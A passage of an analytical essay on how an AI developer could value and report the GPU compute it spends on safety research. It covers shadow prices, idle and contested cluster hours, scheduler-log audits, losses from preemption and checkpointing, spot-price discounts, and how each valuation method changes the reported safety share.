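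That $10 is an average, and the last hour might earn much less. Gan cites estimates that the short-run price elasticity of demand for language-model output is just above one, so a 1% price cut raises sales by slightly more than 1%. A developer that had to cut its prices to sell more would gain hardly any revenue from an extra GPU-hour. But if it is turning customers away at current prices, the extra hour could earn the full $10. Revenue also overstates the company's loss if serving those customers has costs besides compute.

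### Taking compute from customers or from research

If chips are scarce, the cost of a safety experiment depends on whose work it displaces. Gan's model compares customers with capability research, using a scenario based on the AI Futures Project's judgments about risk. In the scenario, a developer takes 18 months to get from AI that can automate coding to AI that outperforms top human experts. The developer starts with 50% of its compute on capability research, 5% on safety research and 45% on serving customers. A regulator wants to reduce the risk of losing control of AI while limiting how much service customers lose.

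Each percentage point of compute taken from capability research lengthens the 18 months by about 0.11 months, or three days. Customers therefore wait longer for better models and for any chips the research frees up. The delay gives safety research more time to produce results before each new level of capability arrives, but it also prolongs exposure to the risks of existing models.

Gan compares taking more compute for safety from capability research with taking it from customers, after safety's share has already risen to about 15% with compute taken from customers. A point taken from research then reduces risk by 25% more than a point taken from customers. Taking a point from customers lowers the model's index of service by 0.39 units. Taking it from research lowers the index by 0.66 units if all the freed chips can later serve customers, and by 0.37 if none can. Taking compute from customers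 therefore reduces service less in the first case and more in the second. The ranking reverses when customers' eventual share of compute is 63.5%.

The starting allocation can also reverse the result. When capability research takes more than 64% of compute, slowing it is the cheaper way to free compute, no matter how many chips customers can eventually use. Gan calculates from Anthropic's filing that at least 73% of its compute spending in the first half of 2026 went to something other than paying customers. But that share includes free users and internal use, so capability research may have taken less than 64%.

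When the best allocation gives some compute to all three uses, one more unit has the same value in each, and that value is the shadow price of compute. If a unit were worth more in safety research than in serving customers, the regulator could do better by moving compute from customers to safety research. Gan's model contains no money prices, so it cannot show whether the shadow price is $6 or $60. The model also leaves out idle chips, so in the example the shadow price applies only to the 40,000 contested safety hours.

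The cost of taking compute from other uses also matters in a dispute about how much AI has sped up AI research. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the evaluator estimated that AI itself caused most of a recent acceleration at the company. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, puts METR's estimate at 80% and argues that it gives too little credit to chips. Researchers who work faster have more experiments to run, so Anthropic would have had good reason to expand its research compute too. Tadepalli uses a formula from Ryan Greenblatt:

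progress ∝ (labour)^0.55 × (R&D compute)^0.45.

If compute grows in proportion to the productivity gain from AI, AI's share of the acceleration falls below half.

Such an expansion makes sense if each extra chip costs the same as the last. Barlark's *Anthropic's Acceleration Had a GPU Budget* (2026), an AI-written summary of the post, reports that Tadepalli thinks this is probably false. The company has to buy more chips or take them from training and customers, and either can become more expensive as research expands. According to the summary, AI's share would reach 80% only if the marginal cost of compute rose about 2.5 times with each doubling. If the cost rose that fast and each unit of progress kept the same value, Greenblatt's formula would justify only about 23% more compute when researchers' productivity doubled. At a constant marginal cost, it would justify twice as much.

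The same formula implies that AI can make safety experiments more expensive without changing them. If researchers' productivity doubles and the number of chips stays fixed, the last hour of research compute becomes 46% more valuable. In the example, its value would rise from $6 to about $8.80, and the reported cost of the same 80,000 safety hours from $244,000 to about $355,000. It is unclear how scarce research compute is at Anthropic. Barlark reports that one researcher there described being limited only by "ideas & compute", while METR saw no significant bottleneck in compute for experiments over the next year.

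### Whose values, and which hours

The $6 figure depends on how much the developer values its own projects. If managers decided that the waiting capability jobs were worth $12 per GPU-hour, the reported cost of safety research would rise to $484,000. A developer confident in its capability research would therefore report a larger safety investment than a sceptical one that ran the same experiments.

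For scheduling, this is a strength, because managers have to choose between jobs by what they think each is worth. The figure also has a clear meaning for outsiders, since it is what the developer believed it was giving up. But the public may value the displaced work differently. Gan's regulator subtracts the added danger of a capability gain before counting its benefits. Someone who thinks a capability experiment is dangerous could consider its delay a benefit, even if the company counts the delay as a $60,000 loss.

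No invoice or ledger contains the $6 either. An auditor could use good scheduler logs to check which safety jobs ran while another suitable job was waiting, but could not confirm what the waiting job was worth. Counting the contested hours also takes some judgment, and moving 10,000 hours from the uncontested group to the contested one adds $59,000. A developer could publish the two counts and its assumed price separately, so readers who distrust the price could substitute their own.

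A shadow price also describes a small change and can mislead about a large one. In an example from *Analyzing Solutions*, a textbook chapter on linear programming, the shadow prices of three limited resources account for a manufacturer's entire profit of $2,100. The shadow price of chips doesn't account for their full value when the best jobs are limited in number. In the small cluster's afternoon, 100 chips at a shadow price of $6 come to $600, but losing all of them would cost $810, the value of the jobs they run.

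Giving back many hours has the opposite effect. If safety teams in the main example released all 40,000 of their contested hours, the first would go to waiting jobs worth $6 an hour and later ones to less valuable jobs. If the value fell steadily to $3, the company would gain $180,000, not the $240,000 it would get by multiplying every hour by the $6 shadow price. A manager can use that price to decide whether to move ten chips for an afternoon, but would need the value of every job that might replace a safety programme to decide whether to close it.

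## Whether idle capacity has another use

In the example cluster, a gap hour costs ten cents under both the marginal rule and the shadow price if no other job could have used it. If another job was waiting, only the shadow price rises, to $6. How much the choice of method matters therefore depends on what the chips would have done without the safety job.

Usage records from two shared clusters help to show whether idle capacity has another use. One cluster belongs to a large technology company and the other to a university, so neither closely matches a frontier developer's.

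### Low-priority work at Alibaba

*Heterogeneity at Hyperscale* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2026) analyzes six months of 2025 records from a cluster at the Chinese technology company Alibaba. The records cover 155,410 GPUs, which 81 internal departments rent. High-priority jobs have guaranteed GPUs. Low-priority jobs cost less, but the scheduler may stop them.

High-priority jobs occupied 68% of the GPUs on average, and low-priority jobs raised the total to 93%. Low-priority jobs therefore filled about 78% of the capacity that high-priority jobs left over. More was left over on the powerful H800 chip, where high-priority jobs occupied only 55% and low-priority jobs raised the total to 87%. If preemptible jobs filled the same share of the example cluster's 150,000 spare hours as they do on average at Alibaba, they would use about 117,000 hours, instead of the 50,000 that safety jobs use.

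Much of Alibaba's low-priority work resembled safety testing. Batch inference, which includes evaluating models and generating data, made up about a fifth of the workload, and 98.6% of it ran at low priority. A preemptible safety evaluation would have competed with these jobs for the same idle capacity.

Spare capacity had other uses at night too. Alibaba's departments reserve extra GPUs for daily peaks and equipment failures, and the company gives them a rebate for releasing those GPUs when they don't need them. The released capacity reached 10,000 GPU-hours around midnight, and low-priority jobs used 90% of it on average.

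Li and colleagues found that jobs had claimed 93% of the cluster. In a later analysis of the same records, *Ineffective Occupancy in Heterogeneous GPU Clusters*, Zhang and Liao (2026) compared 255 million GPU-hours of demand with 588 million of supply, a ratio of 43%. This does not mean that the other 57% was idle, because they added up demand from a summary of job executions that apparently leaves out much of the time that jobs held chips.

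The paper's main finding is that many jobs held GPUs without ever running. In 52.7% of about 40 million execution records, the scheduler had placed the job on machines with enough GPUs, but the job never finished downloading its software and starting up. The figure counts records, not GPU-hours, so a brief failure counts as much as a long one. Still, it means that a job waiting behind a safety experiment might not have produced anything if it had gone first.

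Zhang and Liao also simulated a scheduler that gave priority to the jobs most likely to become ready. Compared with first come, first served, it reduced the share of GPUs held by jobs that never became ready by only 2.4 percentage points when jobs together requested exactly as many GPUs as the cluster had, but by 29.8 points when they requested two and a half times as many. A safety job's place in the queue should likewise matter little unless jobs have to compete for GPUs.

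A frontier developer probably has the same daily cycle as Alibaba and a similarly large number of evaluation jobs. But Alibaba's cluster supports shopping, advertising and logistics, and most of its customer-facing work is running recommendation models. The records also exclude the initial training of very large general-purpose models, which typically happens on separate clusters. Jobs that large leave more capacity idle while they wait to start, so a frontier developer may have more spare capacity than Alibaba at some times and hardly any at others.

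### A two-day queue at Princeton

*Plenty of Room in the Middle* (Sheinberg, Gupta and Li, 2026) reports measurements taken ten times a second on 319 GPUs at Princeton University. Over ten days in the fall of 2024, 150 users submitted 7,399 jobs. The GPUs' computing units were busy 29% of the time, and jobs used 16% of the GPU memory. Yet the median wait was nearly two hours for jobs that needed one GPU and two days for jobs that needed more.

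The 29% figure measures how heavily the GPUs were used, not how many were free. Princeton's scheduler assigns each GPU to one job until that job ends. Half of the jobs used less than 5% of their GPU's computing units on average, but other jobs couldn't use the rest. Jobs that never used their GPUs took up 2.8% of the reserved GPU time, mostly in reservations longer than eight hours.

Princeton's cluster is even less like a frontier developer's than Alibaba's is. Chemists and chemical engineers reserved 61% of the GPU time and computer scientists only 5%, and 95% of jobs requested a single GPU. An AI company has engineers who tune its large jobs, so it should get more work out of each chip. But if its scheduler gives each job exclusive use of its chips, as Princeton's does, it can still have long queues and low utilisation at the same time.

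### How chips can be idle and scarce at once

An idle GPU is useful only to a job that can run on it. More than 99% of jobs on Alibaba's cluster specify a GPU model, so they can't use an idle GPU of another model. Some GPUs sit idle because other jobs have taken all the CPUs on the same machine.

The network layout also limits the use of idle chips for large jobs. Li and colleagues calculated how many additional 128-GPU jobs the cluster could have started. Using A100 chips from anywhere in the cluster, it could have started eight, so at least 1,024 suitable chips were free. But large jobs often need all their chips under one network switch so that the chips can communicate faster. With that requirement, the cluster could not have started any of these jobs on A100s. On H20 chips, the number fell from 32 to 17.

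A small safety evaluation could run on those scattered A100s without taking anything from a 128-GPU job. This is less certain if the operator moves running jobs together to empty whole nodes, as Alibaba does. In a replay of two months of records, Alibaba's method reduced the number of partly filled nodes by 20.2%. A safety job that the scheduler couldn't move or stop might keep a node from becoming available to a larger job.

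Bad time estimates also leave chips idle. Backfill relies on users to state how long their jobs will take, and at Princeton only about a fifth of the requested times were within a factor of two of the actual time. If a user asks for ten hours for a job that needs two, the scheduler won't put it in a four-hour gap, so the chips sit idle even though the job would have fit.

GPUs that are already running a job are harder to share than their low utilisation suggests. On Alibaba's cluster, serving generative models to users filled 94% of the GPU memory but used only 5% of the computing units, so a second large model would not fit. Smaller models leave more memory free, but a second job on the same GPU can slow responses to users. Alibaba's departments also rarely share GPUs. A developer with low utilisation may therefore have very little capacity to offer safety researchers.

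### Other uses for a gap hour

One alternative is batch work for customers who accept a delay in return for a lower price. Suppose the developer in the example could earn $1.50 per GPU-hour from this work after paying for electricity. If safety jobs displaced 10,000 hours of it and the customers went elsewhere, the company would lose $15,000. But the cluster still has 100,000 unused hours, and if the batch work could run in some of them before its deadline, the company would lose nothing. Safety jobs reduce sales only when batch work nearly fills the idle hours or when its deadlines fall in the busiest hours.

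Demand for batch work can also fall at certain times. GPUs running batch inference at Alibaba were much less active at weekends. If fewer jobs were waiting then, a safety evaluation on a Saturday would be less likely to displace another job than the same evaluation on a Tuesday night.

Other research is probably the most common competing use for idle capacity. DeepSeek, for example, moves nodes from serving customers to research and training each night. According to the company's 2025 account, which Atlas Cloud reprinted, serving customers took an average of 226.75 nodes with eight H800 GPUs each, or about 1,800 GPUs, over the 24 hours from noon on February 27.

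At night, DeepSeek released nodes that it didn't need to serve customers. A safety experiment on one of them would still have displaced other research, unless the researchers had run out of jobs to submit.

The developer could also sublet chips, but few renters want two hours on scattered GPUs that the developer may take back at any moment. It could more easily rent out a block of chips it was sure not to need for months. Suppose reserved jobs in the example never use the last 40 chips. Over a 30-day month, those chips supply 28,800 GPU-hours, worth $72,000 in rent at $2.50 an hour. The safety jobs cost the developer that rent only if it would otherwise have sublet the chips, and its own contract may forbid subletting.

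Finally, the developer could switch the chips off. An idle chip still draws some power, which the example's ten cents an hour doesn't include. If that power costs three cents an hour, a safety job on a chip that would otherwise be off costs 13 cents an hour, and 50,000 gap hours cost $6,500 instead of $5,000. Shutting down and restarting machines takes time, so switching them off makes more sense over a quiet weekend than in a two-hour gap.

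### The rental market in 2026

The value of subletting changed quickly during 2026. In April, SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* reported that on-demand rentals of every type of GPU were sold out and that customers were unwilling to give up the chips they had despite higher prices. *AI infrastructure supply and demand* (2026), an August review of disclosures by 42 companies that build or rent out AI hardware, found that 30 named a supply or capacity constraint. On September 23, Nanos, Harshe and Kruse (2026) wrote in *ClusterMAX 3.0*, a SemiAnalysis review of cloud providers, that "GPU supply has gone to zero".

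Two months later, The Information's *Nvidia Chip Demand Tested by Unsold Servers, Falling Rental Rates* described "a sudden overhang of supply". In early December, its *Some AI Developers Are Renting Out Servers They Don’t Need* cited brokers who said that AI startups had committed to too many servers and were quietly trying to rent some out. Faisal's (2026) summary of that report, *Some AI Startups Rented Too Much GPU Power*, adds that one seller is a well-known startup earning tens of millions of dollars a month, and that the surplus capacity sat idle between training runs.

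The surplus may have reached the largest developers too. In *AI*, a commentary from late November, Parekh (2026) describes Anthropic returning rented chips and SpaceX cutting its rents.

These reports don't necessarily conflict, because the market could have changed between September and December. Both sides rely on sources with a financial interest in the market. SemiAnalysis helps AI labs find chips to rent, and brokers earn money from the trades they describe. "Gone to zero" is a loose phrase from the opening of a long review, not a measurement. Brokers' stories about a few startups don't show how much capacity is for sale.

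Some buyers can also face a shortage while others have more capacity than they need. In November, The Information's *AI Inference Startups Are Quietly Buying Their Own Chips* reported that companies serving AI models on rented hardware were having more trouble renting enough. A company that needs a different chip next week may have no use for a block of servers on a long contract.

If rents fell from $2.50 to $1.80 an hour, the rent lost on the 40 surplus chips in the example would fall from $72,000 a month to about $52,000. The shadow price would fall too, but the average cost would stay at $2 until the developer renegotiated its own contracts. Ordinary gap hours are hard to sublet at any price, so the rental market affects their shadow price mostly through the developer's own queue. When researchers can't get chips outside the company, more of their jobs wait inside it, and a safety job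 is more likely to displace one.

If a glut lets the developer return rented chips at short notice, the rent is no longer a committed cost. Any safety jobs that the developer kept the chips for would then be charged the full rent, even under the marginal rule.

### Testing for displacement

An auditor could use the scheduler's logs to check each safety job run in a gap. The job's hours count as contested only if another eligible job was waiting, that job could have fitted the gap, and the safety job delayed it.

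A job was eligible if the scheduler was allowed to start it, which may depend on its team's quota and on whether its input data was ready. To fit the gap, the job needed enough chips of the right model in the right places, with enough memory and CPUs. If the scheduler couldn't stop the job early, the job also had to be due to finish before the gap ended. The auditor should check this using the running time the user requested, because the scheduler didn't know how long the job would actually take.

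Suppose 64 chips on eight whole nodes are free from 8 p.m. to 11 p.m., and a preemptible safety evaluation uses all of them, for a total of 192 gap hours. Four other jobs are queued at 8 p.m.

| Waiting job | Eligible? | Fits the gap? | Delayed by the safety job? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training run, 512 chips | Yes | No, too large | No |
| Data processing, 8 chips for 1 hour | No, team has used its quota | Yes | No |
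| Product evaluation, 16 chips for 2 hours | Yes | Yes | No, starts at once on other chips |
| Research experiment, 32 chips for 3 hours | Yes | Yes | Yes, starts at 11 p.m. |

The safety evaluation displaced only the research experiment, which would have used 96 GPU-hours. No other job needed the evaluation's other 96 GPU-hours. At the values assumed for the example cluster, the evaluation cost the company about $586, compared with $19 if nobody had been waiting.

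To answer the third question, the auditor has to replay the schedule without the safety jobs. Zhang and Liao ran a similar replay to test different job orders, and had to assume that a job's chance of becoming ready did not depend on when it started. In practice, start time can matter, for example because many jobs starting on one machine at the same time slow each other down.

Reserved jobs need a separate check, because they can lose time waiting for a safety job to clear their chips. The delay varies widely between systems. Alibaba's scheduler takes an average of 13 seconds to remove a low-priority job when a high-priority one resumes, and 95% of removals take no more than 48 seconds. In the earlier example, reserved jobs lost 2,500 GPU-hours a month to delays like Runway's. With a 13-second delay, they would lose about 22 GPU-hours. Part of the difference is that Runway's figure also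 includes the time taken to start the reserved job.

Usage records made for other purposes may not be enough for the test. The summary that Zhang and Liao used lists only jobs that the scheduler had already placed, so it can't show who was waiting. Alibaba's machine records contain one snapshot a day and give network locations only from day 109. An auditor would need queue records that show when each job entered the queue and include jobs that users withdrew before the jobs started.

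Even a complete queue can understate demand. Alibaba's departments can't request more than their quotas, so the median scheduling delay of one second doesn't prove that they had all the chips they wanted. Sheinberg and colleagues suspect that long waits for several GPUs lead Princeton's researchers to request only one.

A queue can also overstate demand if it includes empty jobs like those at Ai2, or jobs that fail as soon as they start. An auditor could therefore publish two counts of contested hours, one that includes every delayed job and one that includes only those that later ran successfully. If the research experiment in the table crashed on launch at 11 p.m., the first count would be 96 hours and the second would be zero.

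## How much research a preemptible GPU-hour buys

A spare GPU-hour that displaces no other work costs the developer very little, but interruptions and old chips can make it worth less to safety researchers than a reserved hour. How much less depends heavily on the experiment.

### What an interruption costs

A stopped job has to repeat the work it did since it last saved its state. Kokolis and colleagues found that larger jobs on Meta's clusters typically saved every hour, so they assumed an average loss of half an hour. *From Detection to Recovery* measured an average loss of 0.98 hours over 23 abnormal stops on its 504-GPU cluster, where one stage of training saved every 2.2 hours. Runs lost only three to six minutes when operators stopped them just after a save, but two to three hours in some unexpected failures. A preemption is more like an operator's stop than a hardware failure, so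 a scheduler could avoid much of the loss by preempting the jobs that saved most recently.

Saving and reloading also take time. *Diving into 3D Parallelism with Heterogeneous Spot Instance GPUs* (2025) reports that the saved state of Llama 2 13B takes up 180 gigabytes, which includes the model's weights and the other information needed to resume training. Links to the storage server are typically about ten times slower than links between nodes, so the paper recommends copying as much of the state as possible from nodes that are still running.

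A warning helps if it gives the job enough time to save. Amazon Web Services gives two minutes' notice on its interruptible machines, called *Spot Instances*. Microsoft gives at least 30 seconds, and Google Cloud has an optional notice period of 120 seconds. Many research clusters give no warning, according to *StickyInvoc* (2026). Together AI allows up to five minutes, according to its *Introducing preemptible compute* (2026). The company estimates that saving the full 3.5-terabyte state of a 321-billion-parameter model takes between 22 seconds and four minutes, so the slowest saves would fit within a five-minute warning but not within the shorter ones.

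After a job is interrupted, it has to wait for another gap. Waiting uses no GPU-hours, so it delays the result without reducing the research done per GPU-hour. *GFS* (2025) describes a scheduler for clusters that mix guaranteed and interruptible jobs. Two improvements to the scheduler cut the average time to complete interruptible jobs by 23.5%, partly because the jobs spent less time back in the queue.

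Delay matters most when a test is meant to inform a decision. Suppose a safety team needs 2,000 GPU-hours of tests before a release decision on Friday, but spare capacity that week supplies only 1,500. The remaining tests will finish too late to affect the decision, though they could still find a fault in the model after its release.

### How often to save

A job that saves rarely repeats a lot of work after each interruption, and a job that saves constantly spends its time saving. In 1974 J. W. Young worked out the best compromise for computers that sometimes fail, and J. T. Daly later refined it to include recovery time. Saxena, Hukerikar and colleagues (2024), in *Optimal Checkpoint Interval with Availability as an Objective Function*, give a short derivation. For each interruption,

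lost time = *S* × *M*/*T* + *T*/2 + *R*.

*M* is the average time between interruptions, *T* the interval between saves, *S* the time one save takes and *R* the time to restart. The first term is the total time spent saving, which falls as the interval grows. The second is the work the job has to repeat, on average half an interval, and it rises. Their sum is smallest when they are equal, which gives the Young-Daly rule:

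*T* = √(2*SM*).

If a save takes 2 minutes and interruptions come every 4 hours on average, the interval between saves is √(2 × 2 × 240), or about 31 minutes. In four hours the job spends about 15.5 minutes saving and repeats about 15.5 minutes of work, so it loses 31 of 240 minutes, or 13%. Adding 5 minutes for the restart raises the loss to 15%. At that rate, the example cluster's 50,000 gap hours are equivalent to 42,500 uninterrupted ones.

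Saxena and colleagues also give a formula for availability that adds the repeated work and the restart to the four hours, which puts the loss at about 14%. The 15% figure is better here if the four hours include all the time the job holds its chips, since the scheduler counts all of that time as gap hours.

The loss is sensitive to each input. With the 33-minute average loading time measured on the 504-GPU cluster, it would be 27% instead of 15%. Saving in the background lowers the loss. *Optimizing Effective Training Time for Large-Scale Recommendation Systems* (2026) reports a 77% cut in the time that saving holds up training. The same cut in the example would shorten the best interval between saves to 15 minutes and reduce the loss to 8%.

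The rule works only when interruptions are rare compared with the time a save takes, as *A Scalable and Extensible Checkpointing Scheme for Massively Parallel Simulations* (2017) points out. If the scheduler stopped the job every half hour, the loss would be 53% by the lost-time formula and 39% by the availability formula, which suggests that neither is reliable in that range. The rule also assumes that the average time between interruptions stays constant, which it doesn't when interruptions follow customer demand. A job that predictably loses its chips at seven every morning can save just before then. With a reliable five-minute warning, it would need only one save and one restart per interruption, or 7 minutes in every 240, a loss of 3%.

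Reserved jobs lose time too, so a gap hour that is 85% productive is worth more than 85% of a reserved hour. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) measures "goodput", the share of a run's time spent on training steps that contributed to the final model. Goodput was 77% over a 21.9-day training run and 81% and 86% in two shorter stages. A long run on many chips probably loses a larger share of its time than a small safety experiment would. If an experiment would lose 5% of its time on reserved capacity, each gap hour would be worth 0.85/0.95, or about 89%, of a reserved hour.

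### Which safety experiments tolerate interruption

Few individual safety experiments have published compute figures, so sorting the experiments depends mostly on figures from similar work outside safety research. The table assumes that the scheduler interrupts each job at random, every four hours on average, and that a restart takes five minutes. The last row leaves out the restart time.

| Safety work | Chip time lost |
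|---|---:|
| Independent test prompts, 2 minutes each | 2.5% |
| Analyses of saved activations, 10 minutes each | 4% |
| Training run that saves every 31 minutes | 15% |
| Agent task of 6 hours with no saved progress | 57% |

Independent evaluation runs lose the least time to preemption, because an interruption affects only the prompt in progress. Together AI lists evaluations, comparisons of settings and batch inference among the work that suits its interruptible chips. SemiAnalysis's comparison of GPU clouds found that cost differences between providers shrink to nearly zero for fault-tolerant work such as single-node inference. Most of the time that evaluation runs do lose goes to reloading the model. *StickyInvoc* reduces reloading by keeping the model's state on each connected GPU between inferences.

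Researchers who study a model's internal activity can record it once and analyse it many times. Suppose one layer of a model produces 4,096 numbers for each token (a word or part of a word), at two bytes per number. Recording that layer's output for 100 million tokens takes about 820 gigabytes. A team can then fit hundreds of small classifiers to the recording, each in a few minutes on one chip, without running the original model again. If a job is interrupted, the team loses at most one unfinished fit and the time it takes to reload the data.

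A team can split reinforcement learning between preemptible and guaranteed machines. *RLBoost* (2025) generates the model's attempts on preemptible machines with two H100s each and runs the training on guaranteed ones. It used eight guaranteed H100s for models with 8 and 14 billion parameters, and 16 for a model with 32 billion. A safety team could therefore train models of these sizes to cheat, to study how cheating develops, and do much of the work on preemptible machines, but it would still need some guaranteed chips.

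Losing unfinished attempts doesn't always slow training much. *Spotlight* (2026) tested a similar arrangement for image-generating models, in which the number of interruptible GPUs dropped from eight to four as many as eight times per training round. Resuming half-finished images instead of restarting them shortened a round by at most 4.6%.

Interruptions waste more evaluation time when each test is long. Suppose a model spends six hours on a software task while researchers watch for sabotage. If interruptions came at random, once every four hours on average, only 22% of attempts would finish without one. If each interruption sent the model back to the beginning, the task would take about 14 hours of chip time on average. Saving the model's work and the state of the simulated computer would avoid most of this loss, but the team has to build that into the test.

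Long training runs lose the most time to preemption when they span many nodes. If the scheduler reclaims each node about once every 32 hours, independently of the others, it stops an eight-node job every four hours and a 64-node job every half hour. The eight-node job loses 15% of its time and the 64-node job loses around half. Kokolis and colleagues describe the same effect with hardware failures, where a larger job fails more often and each failure wastes time on more GPUs, so the lost GPU-hours grow with the square of the job's size. Schedulers often reclaim nodes in blocks, which makes the effect weaker for preemption.

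Small jobs on a busy cluster can also lose time when a large high-priority job fails, because the large job can preempt them when it restarts. On one of Meta's clusters, these preemptions accounted for 16% of the productive time lost to hardware failures.

Experiments on a developer's newest model are poorly suited to spare capacity for other reasons. A 321-billion-parameter model like the one in Together AI's estimate takes 642 gigabytes at two bytes per parameter, slightly more than the combined memory of eight 80-gigabyte H100s. Unless the team compresses the model, it needs at least two eight-GPU nodes free at the same time to answer even a single prompt. The newest chips are also likely to be in demand for training and serving customers. Tests of a new model often have to finish before its release, so a reserved hour before the release decision can be worth far more to the safety team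 than several spare hours after it.

### Older chips

Chip quality can matter more than interruptions. A safety team may have old chips, as OpenAI's Superalignment team reportedly did. If an old chip does a third as much training per hour as a new one, the 42,500 useful gap hours in the example equal about 14,200 hours on new chips.

A developer could convert all its hours into hours on one reference chip, but the conversion rate depends on the work. Training speed depends largely on how fast a chip calculates, while the speed of generating text often depends more on how fast the chip reads the model's weights from memory. If the old chip is a third as fast as the new one at training but half as fast at generating text, the same 42,500 hours equal about 14,200 new-chip hours for a team training models and 21,250 for a team generating text. A small experiment that spends most of its time waiting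 for storage might run just as well on either chip.

For other experiments, no conversion works. The weights of Llama 2 13B take up 26 gigabytes at two bytes per parameter. Google Cloud's *GPU pricing* lists the V100, an older Nvidia chip, with 16 gigabytes of memory. A single V100 therefore cannot hold the uncompressed model, however many hours the team has.

Comparing chips by rental price is convenient but can rank them in the wrong order. In Google Cloud's *Spot VMs pricing*, an interruptible machine with eight H100s costs $53.09 an hour, while one with eight of the newer and faster B200s costs $39.63. By price, an H100 would count as 1.34 B200s. Prices for the same hardware also change over time. According to TMTPost's *11月英伟达B200现货租赁价格较半年前上涨28%*, prices for renting B200s immediately rose 28% between May and November 2026, faster than those of older chips. It would be better to time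 a few standard safety tasks on each type of chip and publish the ratios.

### What market discounts measure

The discount on preemptible cloud capacity may not measure how much less a gap hour is worth. Together AI charges a flat 50% of its normal rate, with up to five minutes' warning and no minimum running time. Applying that discount would count the example's 50,000 gap hours as 25,000.

At half price, a buyer who loses 15% of their GPU time to preemption pays 59% of the normal rate for each useful hour. A buyer who would lose more than half is better off with guaranteed machines. Customers who accept the discount therefore expect to lose less than half their time, but we can't tell from the discount how much less.

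Other sellers offer similar discounts on very different terms. Novita AI's *Spot GPU Instances* advertises savings of up to 50%, with a guaranteed first hour and an hour's notice before interruption. Spheron typically takes 20% to 50% off and gives no warning. These discounts don't appear to compensate for lost work, since Spheron's would then be the largest.

The largest clouds advertise bigger discounts, of up to 90% at AWS (*Amazon EC2 Spot Instances Pricing*) and Microsoft and up to 91% at Google Cloud. These are maximums across many kinds of machine, and Google's GPU discounts are often much smaller.

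| Google Cloud, price per GPU-hour | Guaranteed | Preemptible | Discount |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| V100 | $2.48 | $1.49 | 40% |
| T4 | $0.35 | $0.20 | 43% |
| P4 | $0.60 | $0.28 | 54% |
| P100 | $1.46 | $0.65 | 56% |

For the H100, Thunder Compute, a Google competitor, lists Google's guaranteed eight-chip machine at $87.83 an hour, which would make the discount about 40%. The gap between the P100 and V100 discounts more likely reflects demand for the two chips than a large difference in how much interruptions hurt their users. AWS adjusts its interruptible prices according to long-term trends in supply and demand. AWS's *Amazon EC2 Spot Instances* puts the average interruption frequency below 5%, which could hardly justify a 90% discount on its own. That average covers many machines without GPUs, so it is weak evidence of how often AI jobs are interrupted.

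Sellers also choose discounts strategically. In *Cloud Pricing*, Dierks and Seuken (2022) note that clouds have to keep many machines idle for maintenance and for customers with long-term contracts. Renting those machines out cheaply can tempt away customers who would have paid full price, but in their model a cloud can typically still increase its profit this way. By contrast, *Fixed and Market Pricing for Cloud Services* (2012) concluded that a fixed price alone generally earns more. In both analyses, the seller mainly cares about which customers will switch, and the hours those customers lose matter only through their effect on that choice.

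In June 2018, Google announced that it would raise its discount on preemptible GPUs from 50% to 70% across all its GPUs (Kleban, 2018, *Introducing improved pricing for Preemptible GPUs*). An increase that large and uniform was probably not because of a change in how much work customers lost to preemption.

The discount also depends on which full price is used. AWS's *Pricing and usage model updates for Amazon EC2 instances* (2025) announced cuts of up to 45% to the guaranteed price of H100 machines. If a guaranteed chip had cost $10 and an interruptible one $5, a 45% cut to the guaranteed price alone would have shrunk the discount from 50% to 9%. List prices also overstate what customers pay. In October 2026, EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026) reported a median advertised price of $3.53. A 50% discount from that advertised price is only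 a 36% discount from the $2.74 transaction price.

### Adjusted hours or raw hours

In the example, a developer could report 50,000 gap hours if it counts all the time that safety jobs held the chips, or 42,500 if it counts only the time that was useful to researchers.

The case for adjusting is that under a raw count, the developer gets more credit when more work is wasted. Suppose an experiment needs 850 hours of useful work. A team that saves its progress sensibly and loses 15% of its hours will use 1,000 gap hours, while a careless team that loses half will use 1,700. The careless team's research is no better, but raw hours make the developer's investment in it look 70% larger. With adjusted hours, the developer also gets credit for longer warnings and faster restarts, which help safety researchers without using more chips.

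On the other hand, adjusting the total lets the developer choose more assumptions. At the loss rates in the table, 50,000 hours are worth 48,750 if they all go to short prompts and 42,500 if they all go to training. An auditor can check the raw total against the scheduler's logs, but a single adjusted figure doesn't show the mix of work or the assumed losses. Adjusting only gap hours would also understate their value relative to reserved hours, since reserved training jobs can lose a fifth of their time. Goodput also doesn't account for speed, so a job that keeps every step it completes has high goodput even if it gets little done per hour.

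Measured losses are harder to manipulate than assumed ones. *From Detection to Recovery* identified the time of each save from bursts of writing to shared storage, then compared it with the time the run stopped. An auditor could do the same for safety jobs that save in recognisable bursts.

A public report should probably give raw hours with a good description, because readers can adjust those themselves but cannot easily undo someone else's adjustment. The developer in the example would report 50,000 gap hours, broken down by chip type and kind of experiment, and state that jobs lost 7,500 of them to saving progress, repeating work and restarting. It could give the same breakdown for reserved safety jobs and list any evaluations that finished too late to inform the decision they were meant for.

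## How each valuation changes the reported safety share

Public statements about safety investment usually give a single percentage. The developer of the example cluster ran 80,000 GPU-hours of safety research in the month, which it could report as 3.6%, 5.3%, 8.9% or 10.0% of its total, depending on the valuation method. If it values safety work by one method and the total by another, the figure can reach 26.7%.

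| How the developer values the month | Safety | Total | Safety share |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Gap hours at marginal cost, reserved hours at $2 | $65,000 | $1,805,000 | 3.6% |
| All jobs at shadow prices | $244,000 | $4,564,000 | 5.3% |
| All hours at $2 | $160,000 | $1,800,000 | 8.9% |
| GPU-hours used, with no prices | 80,000 | 800,000 | 10.0% |
| Safety at shadow prices, total at book cost | $244,000 | $1,800,000 | 13.6% |
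| Every safety hour at $6, total at book cost | $480,000 | $1,800,000 | 26.7% |

Book cost is the committed cost in the developer's accounts. In the first row, the total is the book cost plus $5,000 of electricity for the gap jobs.

The 8.9% and 10.0% figures differ only in how they treat unused capacity. The $1.8 million includes $200,000 for hours that nobody used. Without that $200,000, safety's $160,000 would be 10.0% of $1.6 million, the same as its share of the hours used. Safety's 80,000 hours are 8.9% of practical capacity and 8.0% of theoretical capacity.

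The shadow-price total values capability work by the same rule as safety work, at $6 for each of 720,000 reserved hours, on the assumption that another job was waiting for each hour. It does not measure actual spending.

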